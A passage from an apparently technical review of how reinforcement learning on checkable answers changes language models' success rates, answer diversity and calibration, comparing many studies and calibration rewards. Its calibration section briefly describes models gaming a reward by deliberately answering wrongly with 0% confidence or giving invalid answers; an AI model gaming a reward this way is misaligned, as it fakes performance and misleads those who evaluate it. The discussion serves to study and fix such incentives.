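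Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are an illusion. They treat the model's answers as a bell curve centered away from the target. Widening the curve at first increases its overlap with the target, but widening it further reduces the overlap. The analogy is loose for mathematics, where an answer close to the right one is still wrong. A rise in both entropy and accuracy also doesn't establish that the higher entropy caused the higher accuracy.

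Althoubi interprets the low entropy at the natural end as a sign of the same concentration found among wrong answers, which disappears when the model has to continue. But Ghosal and colleagues drew all their answers after the same trace. Such answers mostly copy the trace, so they agree even if a fresh attempt would reach a different answer. Ghosal and colleagues' entropy therefore measures how firmly the model has settled on an answer within one trace, while Althoubi's index compares separate attempts.

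Ghosal and colleagues also divided the same number of tokens among separate attempts and took a majority vote on the answer. With a budget of 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, voting raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by about 10 points over a single normal attempt, while forced continuation lowered it by about 12.

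## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers moves confidence

Researchers often say that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pushes a model's confidence towards zero or one. This can mean that the starting success rate becomes extreme, so the model solves a given problem almost always or almost never. It can also mean that the model's answers concentrate on one value, right or wrong, or that its stated confidence ends up near one end of the scale. An example with invented numbers for the 7¹⁰⁰ problem shows how each of these changes can happen without the others.

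| State of the model | Success rate | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Only stated confidence saturates | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| All attempts end at 9 (right) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All attempts end at 8 (wrong) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the success rate has gone to zero while agreement and stated confidence have gone to one.

### Success rates before and after training

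*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of exactly zero.

Much of the other evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem with success rate p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, a success rate of 1% gives a 92% chance of at least one correct answer, while a rate of 0.01% gives only 2.5%. A large k therefore reveals changes among very low success rates. In these studies, trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them at large k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) interprets this crossover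 as polarization, in which some problems move towards certain success while others become harder to solve.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tracked changes on individual problems, which an average would hide. They drew 256 responses to each MATH-500 problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Of the 78 problems the model had solved 65 to 128 times before training, 83.3% rose above 128 and one fell below 65. Of those it had solved one to four times, 61.1% stayed in that range and 16.7% dropped to zero.

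Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves performance on easier problems at the expense of the hardest ones, but the drop to zero is weak evidence for this. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 256, 256 new attempts will all fail about 37% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. At 4 in 256, the chance is about 2%. A drop to zero in one problem out of six could therefore be mostly sampling noise. On the training problems, the average success rate in this hard group rose by 0.6 percentage points.

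Yang (2026), *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, provides stronger evidence. Yang tested models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem before and after training and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The starting models were reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column below is calculated from Yang's reported differences.

| Trained model | Average success rate, before and after | Problems solved only before training | Problems solved only after training |
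|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% → 68% | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% → 72% | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% → 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% → 78% | 22 | 21 |

Between 1% and 3% of the problems went from at least one success to none. Some of these losses are probably sampling noise too, since the starting model had solved 16 of DeepScaleR's 33 lost problems only once. But noise can't explain the clearest case, two AIME 2024 problems that the starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. When Yang split the new attempts into halves, the first problem had 53 and 52 successes, and the second had none in either half.

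Yang also found that the trained models did better on hard problems on average, although results differed sharply from problem to problem. Of the 27 problems that the starting model had solved exactly once, DeepScaleR never solved 59% and ProRL never solved 44%. On the rest, their success rates rose to a median of seven times the starting model's. RLVR therefore makes some hard problems much easier, but the model stops solving others, which are a small share of all the problems tested.

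The token limit can distort such comparisons. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens on a different set of problems, the starting model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of attempts and DeepScaleR in 12.2%, which exaggerated the benefit of training. Yang tested nine public models with limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens and found statistical support for a crossover in only one of them, and only barely. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, both 1.5-billion-parameter models had a crossover, but neither 7-billion-parameter model did.

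A model's success rate on a problem can rise from zero and fall back to zero during one training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a model failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model could solve some of them by the second pass through the training data, but by the twentieth it could no longer solve some of those.

### How a success rate can fall to zero

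The reward itself gives no reason for a correct answer to become rarer. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and r is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each trace y by a factor that depends only on the reward:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

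Adding up the correct and the wrong traces gives the new success rate q in terms of the old rate p:

q / (1 − q) = e^(1/λ) × p / (1 − p)

At this optimum, the odds of success rise by the same factor on every problem. If the factor is 9, a success rate of 50% becomes 90% and a rate of 1% becomes about 8%.

Yang explains the losses by adding a sharpening effect, which raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. For example, suppose the power is 2, three of eight attempts at the 7¹⁰⁰ problem are correct, and each answer is treated as a single output. If the five wrong attempts all end at 8, the right answer has weight 3² = 9 and the wrong one 5² = 25, so the success rate falls from 37.5% to 26%. If the five wrong attempts all end at different values, their combined weight is only 5 × 1² = 5, and the success rate rises to 64%. The reward then raises both success rates,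 but it may not fully offset the fall in the first case.

Training can therefore raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that started at the same rate, depending on whether the model's wrong answers to each problem agree with one another. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR helps when the most frequent answer is correct and harms when the correct answer appears but a wrong answer is more frequent.

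Another cause, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a group of attempts provides no learning signal if every attempt is wrong. With groups of eight, this happens 97% of the time when the success rate is 1 in 256, but only 6% when it is 30%. Easier problems therefore determine most of the updates. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, these updates also change its behaviour on hard ones and can make a rare correct solution even rarer.

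Yang examined the 33 lost problems for each of DeepScaleR and ProRL. Over 99% of the attempts ended normally with an answer in the required format, so the token limit did not cause the failures. The most common wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. In about half the cases, it was also the starting model's most common wrong answer.

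In one trace, the model noticed that certain corner regions in a probability problem overlapped, the step it needed to reach the correct answer of 179/250. It then doubted this step and answered 89/125, the same answer it gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

To test how firmly ProRL had settled on wrong answers, Yang took nine problems that its base model could solve but ProRL no longer could, and had ProRL continue from the opening tokens of the base model's correct traces. Given the first 128 tokens, none of ProRL's 288 continuations reached the correct answer. The share that did rose to 2.3% with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% with 4,096.

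### Fewer different answers

To compare how much different training methods concentrate a model's answers, Yang trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, then counted the answers each model gave in 256 attempts per problem.

| Training | Different answers per problem | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 51% |
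| GRPO | 4.0–4.4 | 83–85% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.6 | 69% |

The share of the most common answer rose by 32 to 34 points under GRPO, while the average success rate rose by about 23 points in the version with groups of eight. Some of the extra agreement is therefore probably on wrong answers, which fits Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match each other more often when reasoning is turned on.

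*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tests whether sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, can restore the lost answers. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but not to the base model's level. Some correct answers had apparently become too rare for a general increase in randomness to bring them back.

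### The proof that training ends in a single trace

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR. For one problem, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct traces:

J = Σ π(y), over all correct traces y

Without a term that rewards variety, J depends only on the total probability a policy gives to correct traces. Suppose two traces reach the remainder 9 by different routes. A policy that always writes one of them has J = 1, and so does a policy that writes each half the time. The paper states that any policy that maximizes J without such a term puts all its probability on a single correct trace, but these policies are only the corner points of the set of best policies. In its appendix proof, the paper acknowledges that every mixture of correct traces is equally good.

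A weaker result holds for answers. Every optimal policy puts all its probability on correct traces, so if a problem has one right answer, every attempt gives it. The success rate and the agreement between attempts are then both 100%, and a stated confidence of 100% would be perfectly calibrated. The optimum is therefore extreme but not overconfident. An optimal policy doesn't need to give any single trace a high probability, since it could spread its attempts evenly over a thousand correct ones.

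If the model can't produce a correct trace for a problem, J is zero whatever it writes and every policy is equally good, so the proof has no implications for that problem. GRPO gets no signal from such a problem either, so any change in the model's confidence on it must come from training on other problems.

Ma and colleagues argue that this spillover should occur because a model's output probabilities change continuously with its input. Extreme probabilities on a training problem should therefore carry over to inputs close to it. The correct answer can change abruptly between such inputs, so the model may be very confident and wrong on a similar problem. This is plausible, but continuity doesn't establish how far the effect extends or whether it reaches a new competition problem.

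They also show a more direct reason for confidence to rise. If confidence is higher on correct attempts than on wrong ones, a training step that raises accuracy also raises average confidence. Suppose confidence averages 90% on correct attempts and 70% on wrong ones. If training raises the success rate from 50% to 80% without changing these averages, overall confidence rises from 80% to 86%. But accuracy rises by 30 points and confidence by only 6, so this effect alone reduces overconfidence. For overconfidence to grow, something else must also happen, such as a rise in confidence on wrong attempts.

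### Why the reward gives stated confidence no target

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem and reports a confidence after each.

| Attempt | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99% | 1 | +1 |
| Correct | 60% | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | 99% | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 60% | 0 | −1 |

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that changing any of these confidence figures would not change the reward, so nothing in the objective corrects a confident error.

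Stated confidence can change even when the reward depends only on the answer. In standard GRPO, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, including the tokens that state the confidence, so a report of 99% becomes more likely after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one. For a given trace and answer, these effects on the confidence tokens cancel out on average, because every possible report would earn the same reward. In a real run with few samples they don't cancel exactly, so the reports can drift. Training on answers also changes parameters that affect the reports.

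This drift may favour high values because models already report high confidence before RLVR. During training, a model learns only from the figures it writes, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes for training that does reward calibration. If a model nearly always writes 95% or 100%, sharpening its output would make these figures even more common, and low figures would hardly ever appear.

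### The Qwen3-8B run

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps, with its thinking mode off and responses limited to 3,000 tokens. They report that its mean confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The positive calibration error, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) worsens overconfidence.

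The full results are more mixed. The two error figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and apply only to confidence computed from token probabilities.

| Measure, average of five benchmarks | Token probability, before | Token probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
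| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both measures, and the positive error also fell for stated confidence. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, whose ECE fell on all five benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B, whose ECE fell on four. Higher accuracy alone can lower ECE, so the decline in AUROC is the clearer sign of damage, especially for stated confidence, whose AUROC ended close to chance.

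The rise in the positive error is hard to interpret because the reported values do not fit the published formula. Under that formula, the positive error is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, but after training it is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The researchers may have averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over only the answers in overconfident bins. If so, the value measures how large the gap was for those answers, but not how many of them there were.

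The mean confidence figures don't fit the other results either. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. On AIME 2024 before training, that sum is 0.74 for token probability and 0.79 for stated confidence, both below the reported mean of 0.88. After training, the sums are 0.80 and 0.92, below the reported 0.98. The reported means must therefore come from a different calculation or set of answers. They show a rise in some form of confidence but can't be compared with the accuracy and calibration figures in the table.

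### Stated confidence near 100%

Finlay and colleagues provide clearer evidence of saturation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Both models had already learned to state a confidence in a fixed format. In the RLVR version, training rewarded correct answers but not calibration. The last column is the upper limit on average confidence, which equals the actual average if the model is overconfident at every level.

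| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before RLVR | 0.761 | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.969 |
| 7B, after RLVR | 0.789 | 0.211 | 0.502 | 1.000 |
| 30B, before RLVR | 0.751 | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.888 |
| 30B, after RLVR | 0.833 | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.995 |

After RLVR, the 7B model's ECE equals its error rate, as it would if the model reported 100% confidence every time. Its Brier score of 0.210 is also consistent with this. Before RLVR, the model already reported about 97% on average, so its confidence had little room to rise. Training mainly removed the remaining variation, which had contained some information about which answers were wrong. The 30B model's average confidence rose more, from about 89% to more than 99%.

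Confidence shifted towards 100% and hardly at all towards 0%. If the models had moved to 100% confidence on right answers and 0% on wrong ones, AUROC would have risen to 1, but it fell to about 0.5. Finlay and colleagues selected each method's checkpoint by its combined ranking on ECE and AUROC, so a poor choice of checkpoint does not explain the fall.

Confidence also saturated outside mathematics. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, the 30B model was right 5% of the time after RLVR but reported about 99% confidence. The 7B model's confidence was less extreme, averaging about 84%, with an AUROC of 0.63.

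### Reinforcement learning that improved calibration

*Thinking Out Loud* also measures stated confidence but reports the opposite trend. It compares ordinary chat models, models that other developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two distilled models that were trained further with reinforcement learning, DeepCoder-14B on coding problems and Skywork-32B on mathematics. The table combines results from AIME 2024 and 2025, with five runs on each.

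| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.87 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 0.81 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then RL | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.90 |
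| Skywork-32B | Distilled, then RL | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.70 |

Neither RL model's confidence is saturated, since DeepCoder's average can't have been above 80% or Skywork's above 70%. DeepCoder's ECE fell by 0.12 as its accuracy rose by 11 points, so higher accuracy could explain almost all of the improvement. Skywork is stronger evidence of improvement because its ECE fell and its AUROC rose even though its accuracy dropped by 14 points. But that drop is odd for a model trained further on mathematics, and may indicate a problem with the test setup.

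Both RL models had a lower ECE than the distilled models they were trained from on all six question sets, which cover science, logic and facts as well as mathematics. AUROC rose in nine of the twelve comparisons. RLVR therefore doesn't always make stated confidence worse.

The confidence measure can't explain the conflict with Finlay and colleagues, because both studies asked models to state their confidence. The type of question doesn't seem to explain it either, because the results also differ on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which both studies used. After reinforcement learning, ECE on those questions was 0.609 and 0.400 for Finlay and colleagues' models, but 0.225 for DeepCoder and 0.174 for Skywork.

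Differences between the starting models could matter. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B already had AUROCs above 0.8 on AIME, while Finlay and colleagues' models started at 0.64 and 0.61 on their mathematics problems. The distilled models also write long traces, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing alternatives and backtracking from such traces made stated confidence worse. Reinforcement learning may preserve the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers where long reasoning already supports it, and eliminate a weak gap where it doesn't. Ma and colleagues' run fits this pattern, since the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in a model with its thinking mode off.

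Another possible explanation is that Finlay and colleagues' models stated their confidence during training, so the correctness reward acted directly on the tokens that expressed it. But Ma and colleagues trained with GRPO on ordinary prompts and asked for confidence only during testing, and AUROC still fell. No study has varied the starting model and the training prompt separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

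The apparent effect of reinforcement learning on calibration also depends on which model is used for comparison. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report ECE on factual questions that all models of the same size had attempted. At 14 billion parameters, it was 0.598 for the chat model, 0.692 after distillation and 0.684 after reinforcement learning. The RL model was worse calibrated than the chat model but slightly better than the distilled model it was trained from. The number of questions that the models declined to answer fell from 1,136 to 102 with distillation and barely changed after reinforcement learning.

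### Confidence before, during and after the trace

Comparing models from different developers leaves many differences uncontrolled. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The supervised version learned from correct traces written by a larger model. The RL version learned by GRPO from right-or-wrong rewards. The third version, trained by on-policy distillation, wrote its own traces and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them.

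Li and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were, using the same kind of average over the most probable tokens as Liu and colleagues. Before the trace, they measured it at the first token and tested whether it predicted which problems a majority vote would solve. After the trace, they averaged it over all the tokens in each trace, kept the most confident 10% of traces and took a vote among them. The figures are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

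| Version | AUROC before the trace | Majority vote of all traces | Vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The RL version's AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, so its first-token probabilities tended to be more concentrated on problems it would fail. Li and colleagues interpret this as a weaker ability to judge difficulty. But the signal still contains information, because reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than that of any other version.

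First-token concentration is also a crude measure of confidence in solving a problem. The first token may only determine whether the solution opens with "To" or "First", and training can make one opening nearly automatic. The model's hidden states could still contain a good estimate of its starting success rate, since researchers using probes have found such estimates in other models before the first token. The researchers also did not ask the model how likely it was to succeed.

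After the trace, only the RL version gained much from filtering, with accuracy rising from 57.4% to 62.8%. The largest increase was on AIME 2025, from 29.3% to 40.7%, but that is only about three more of its 30 problems. The gain on MATH-500, from 83.2% to 86.7%, is about 17 problems. Filtering compares attempts at the same problem, so these gains can't come merely from recognizing easy problems. Althoubi found no benefit from weighting votes by confidence, but did not test discarding attempts.

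This result can hold even when stated confidence is saturated, because a model can report 100% after every answer while its token probabilities still differ between good and bad traces. Ma and colleagues found a similar contrast after GRPO, when token probability had an AUROC of 0.749 and stated confidence only 0.532.

On AIME 2024, Li and colleagues also tracked average token confidence through right and wrong traces. In the supervised version, right traces had higher confidence almost throughout. In the RL version, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable at first, then separated quickly. In the on-policy distilled version, wrong traces had higher confidence than right ones in the later part, which explains why filtering by confidence made its voting less accurate.

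The researchers used these patterns to choose which part of each trace to trust. For the RL version, a vote using confidence from only the last 40% of each trace reached 63.5% when they kept the top 5% of traces. They chose this interval using AIME 2024, which is one of the four test sets, so the result may be slightly too high.

The same method is harder to use for stopping a trace early because it depends on the trace's final length. Li and colleagues define the position of token t as t/m, where m is the length of the finished trace. Their rule for the RL version ignores confidence in the first 20% of the trace, but a model that has written 2,000 tokens could be 20% of the way through a 10,000-token trace or halfway through a 4,000-token one. A system that stops traces early would need to predict the final length or use a fixed token count, and a fixed count would fall at different stages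 of different traces.

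## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Plain RLVR can push a model's stated confidence to nearly 100%, because the reward depends only on the answer. The usual remedy is to add a term that scores the confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then state a confidence s between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (s − c)²

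where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and most later work uses it as a baseline.

### Why honest reports earn the most

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − s)², and a wrong one earns −s². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − s)²] − (1 − p) × s² = p² − (s − p)²

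The second term disappears only when s = p, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by reporting p. With p = 0.6, reporting 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 100% gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the squared error on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages, its accuracy fell to zero.

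Other scoring rules can replace the squared error if their penalties are limited. Let S(s, c) be the penalty and λ the reward for a correct answer. With honest reports, the expected reward is

W(p) = λp − p × S(p, 1) − (1 − p) × S(p, 0)

and its slope is λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. A better answer therefore never earns less as long as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p. For the squared error, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never above 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit as p approaches 0. With λ = 1 and the logarithmic score, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. An honest attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 65%.

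Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task where the model had to predict the next draw, which had five possible outcomes, from at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. With the squared error, it still attempted the task and was right 34.4% of the time. This failure with the logarithmic score did not occur on HotpotQA, where accuracy was only slightly lower than with the squared error (59.5% against 62.1%).

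### Results on mathematics and other questions

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. They tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and held-out problems from the training collection, and on five sets of factual, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
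| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR, with a separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. A second language model, trained to judge the RLVR model's finished solutions, matched RLCR on ECE and had a better AUROC. However, RLCR needed only one model and worked better on other kinds of questions, although its ECE on those was still high, at 0.25.

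RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. On HotpotQA, most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than this analysis. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR models reached 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

The proof for RLCR concerns the best possible policy, but training could still run into trouble on the way there. Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, the parameter changes that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration point in opposing directions. They define the confidence on a problem as an average over the traces y that the model might write, each with its own confidence φ(y):

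confidence = Σ π(y) × φ(y)

To lower this average, training has to make high-confidence traces less common. If these traces are also correct more often, accuracy falls. The agreement between the two gradients is

−(∂ℓ/∂confidence) × Cov(c, φ)

where ℓ is the calibration loss and Cov is the covariance over attempts at one problem. In an overconfident model the derivative is positive, so the product is negative whenever correct attempts have higher confidence than wrong ones.

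The argument assumes that confidence is higher on correct attempts than on incorrect ones at the same problem, which may no longer hold after RLVR. It also concerns only the steepest direction of change. A model that states its confidence can improve its calibration without changing its accuracy by writing the same reasoning and then a lower number.

The calculation also treats accuracy as a fixed target, although a rise in accuracy narrows the gap too. Suppose the loss is (confidence − accuracy)² and both parts can change. The agreement between the gradients is then

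2 × (confidence − accuracy) × a(1 − a) × (1 − d)

where a is accuracy and d is the average confidence on correct attempts minus the average on wrong ones. Since d can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict therefore depends on holding the target fixed.

One reward for the whole response can cause interference even without a general conflict. Suppose a model solves a problem in all four attempts and reports 100%, 100%, 100% and 20% confidence. The RLCR rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.84. The last attempt gets an advantage of −0.48, so training makes both its correct reasoning and its low confidence less likely.

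Ma and colleagues avoid this with decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), which rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and separately rewards the confidence tokens for calibration. The confidence target combines the attempt's own result with the success rate of its group. The table compares the stated-confidence results of their GRPO run on Qwen3-8B with those of RLCR and DCPO, averaged over the same five mathematics benchmarks.

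| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO reduced ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, but RLCR reduced it almost as much. DCPO has a clearer advantage in accuracy, although part of that advantage comes from the choice of comparison, since the GRPO model reached 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence. On code, DCPO had an average ECE of 0.175, compared with 0.287 for GRPO, with the same accuracy.

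The confidence reward in DCPO penalises the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, although the paper's optimality theorem assumes one. Suppose 60% of a group's attempts succeed, and the model can't tell its correct attempts from its wrong ones. If the target confidence is the average of the attempt's own score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong) and the group's success rate, it is 80% for a correct attempt and 30% for a wrong one. Reporting 60% then gives an average error of 24 percentage points, while reporting 80% gives 20, so the reward favours overconfidence, whereas a penalty on the squared error would favour reporting 60%.

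### How much accuracy the calibration reward costs

Finlay and colleagues compared several rewards using the same starting checkpoint, training set and algorithm for each model size. RLCR lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.3 points in the 7B model and 0.7 points in the 30B model. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) also compare models trained with and without the calibration term. The table compares mathematics accuracy within each paper because the problem sets differ between papers.

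| Work | Starting model | RLVR | RLCR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Command R7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | −0.3 |
| Finlay and colleagues | North Mini Code (30B) | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
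| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |
| Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 73.1% | +2.8 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |

Most changes are about two points or less, and two are gains, so a large loss is not inevitable. The biggest loss is in the only model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Such models write long traces, but a single run isn't enough to tell whether the long reasoning caused the loss.

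Accuracy outside mathematics needs to be checked separately. Finlay and colleagues' 30B model scored 59.9% on GPQA's science questions after RLVR but 42.8% after RLCR. The 7B model showed no such drop.

Lee and Lee recovered part of the loss by training the model to report separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. Their reward penalizes any difference between the two when the answer is correct, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. In the distilled model, accuracy rose from 52.1% under RLCR to 56.7%, and ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.25 on mathematics and from 0.28 to 0.19 on other questions.

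### Confidence before and after thinking

Finlay and colleagues train a model to state one confidence before it thinks and another after it answers, each with its own target. The two calibration rewards are

before thinking: 1 − (s_before − group success rate)²

after answering: 1 − (s_after − c)²

Training adds these to the rewards for correctness and correct formatting. The first report is hard to train alongside the rest because all attempts at a problem share the same target. If the model always writes the same number, every attempt gets the same reward and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first report alone for 400 of the 500 steps in the 7B model and 100 in the 30B model.

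The table shows the final confidence report on held-out mathematics problems. The "Group target" model states its confidence only after answering but learns to match the group's success rate.

| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
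| Group target | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
| Two reports | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

Two reports clearly helped the 7B model. In the 30B model, RLCR had already lowered ECE to 0.029, so it had little room to improve. The group target is the same for right and wrong attempts at a problem, yet the AUROC with it was close to 0.8. Much of the discrimination in all these models may therefore come from telling easy problems from hard ones.

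Finlay and colleagues tested whether the targets matter by swapping them. They trained the report before thinking on the single outcome and the report after answering on the group.

| Questions | ECE, 7B, matched | ECE, 7B, swapped | ECE, 30B, matched | ECE, 30B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
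| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

The matched targets gave a lower ECE in all six comparisons outside mathematics, but in only one of the two on mathematics. Swapping the targets probably harms the confidence reported after the answer more than the confidence reported before thinking. Before thinking, a single outcome is a noisy target, but reporting the success rate still minimizes the expected squared error. After the answer, training on the group's success rate gives the model almost no incentive to lower its confidence when a particular attempt goes wrong.

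The change between the two reports shows how much the model learns from its own attempt. On the questions outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 4.97 points when the answer was correct and fell by 3.61 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction but small, since a model that could judge its finished answers perfectly would move to 100% or 0%.

Neither report covers the middle of the trace. Hosseini and colleagues trained models to report a probability at that stage, but for the model's own answer rather than for its chance of being correct.

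### The effect of dividing by the standard deviation

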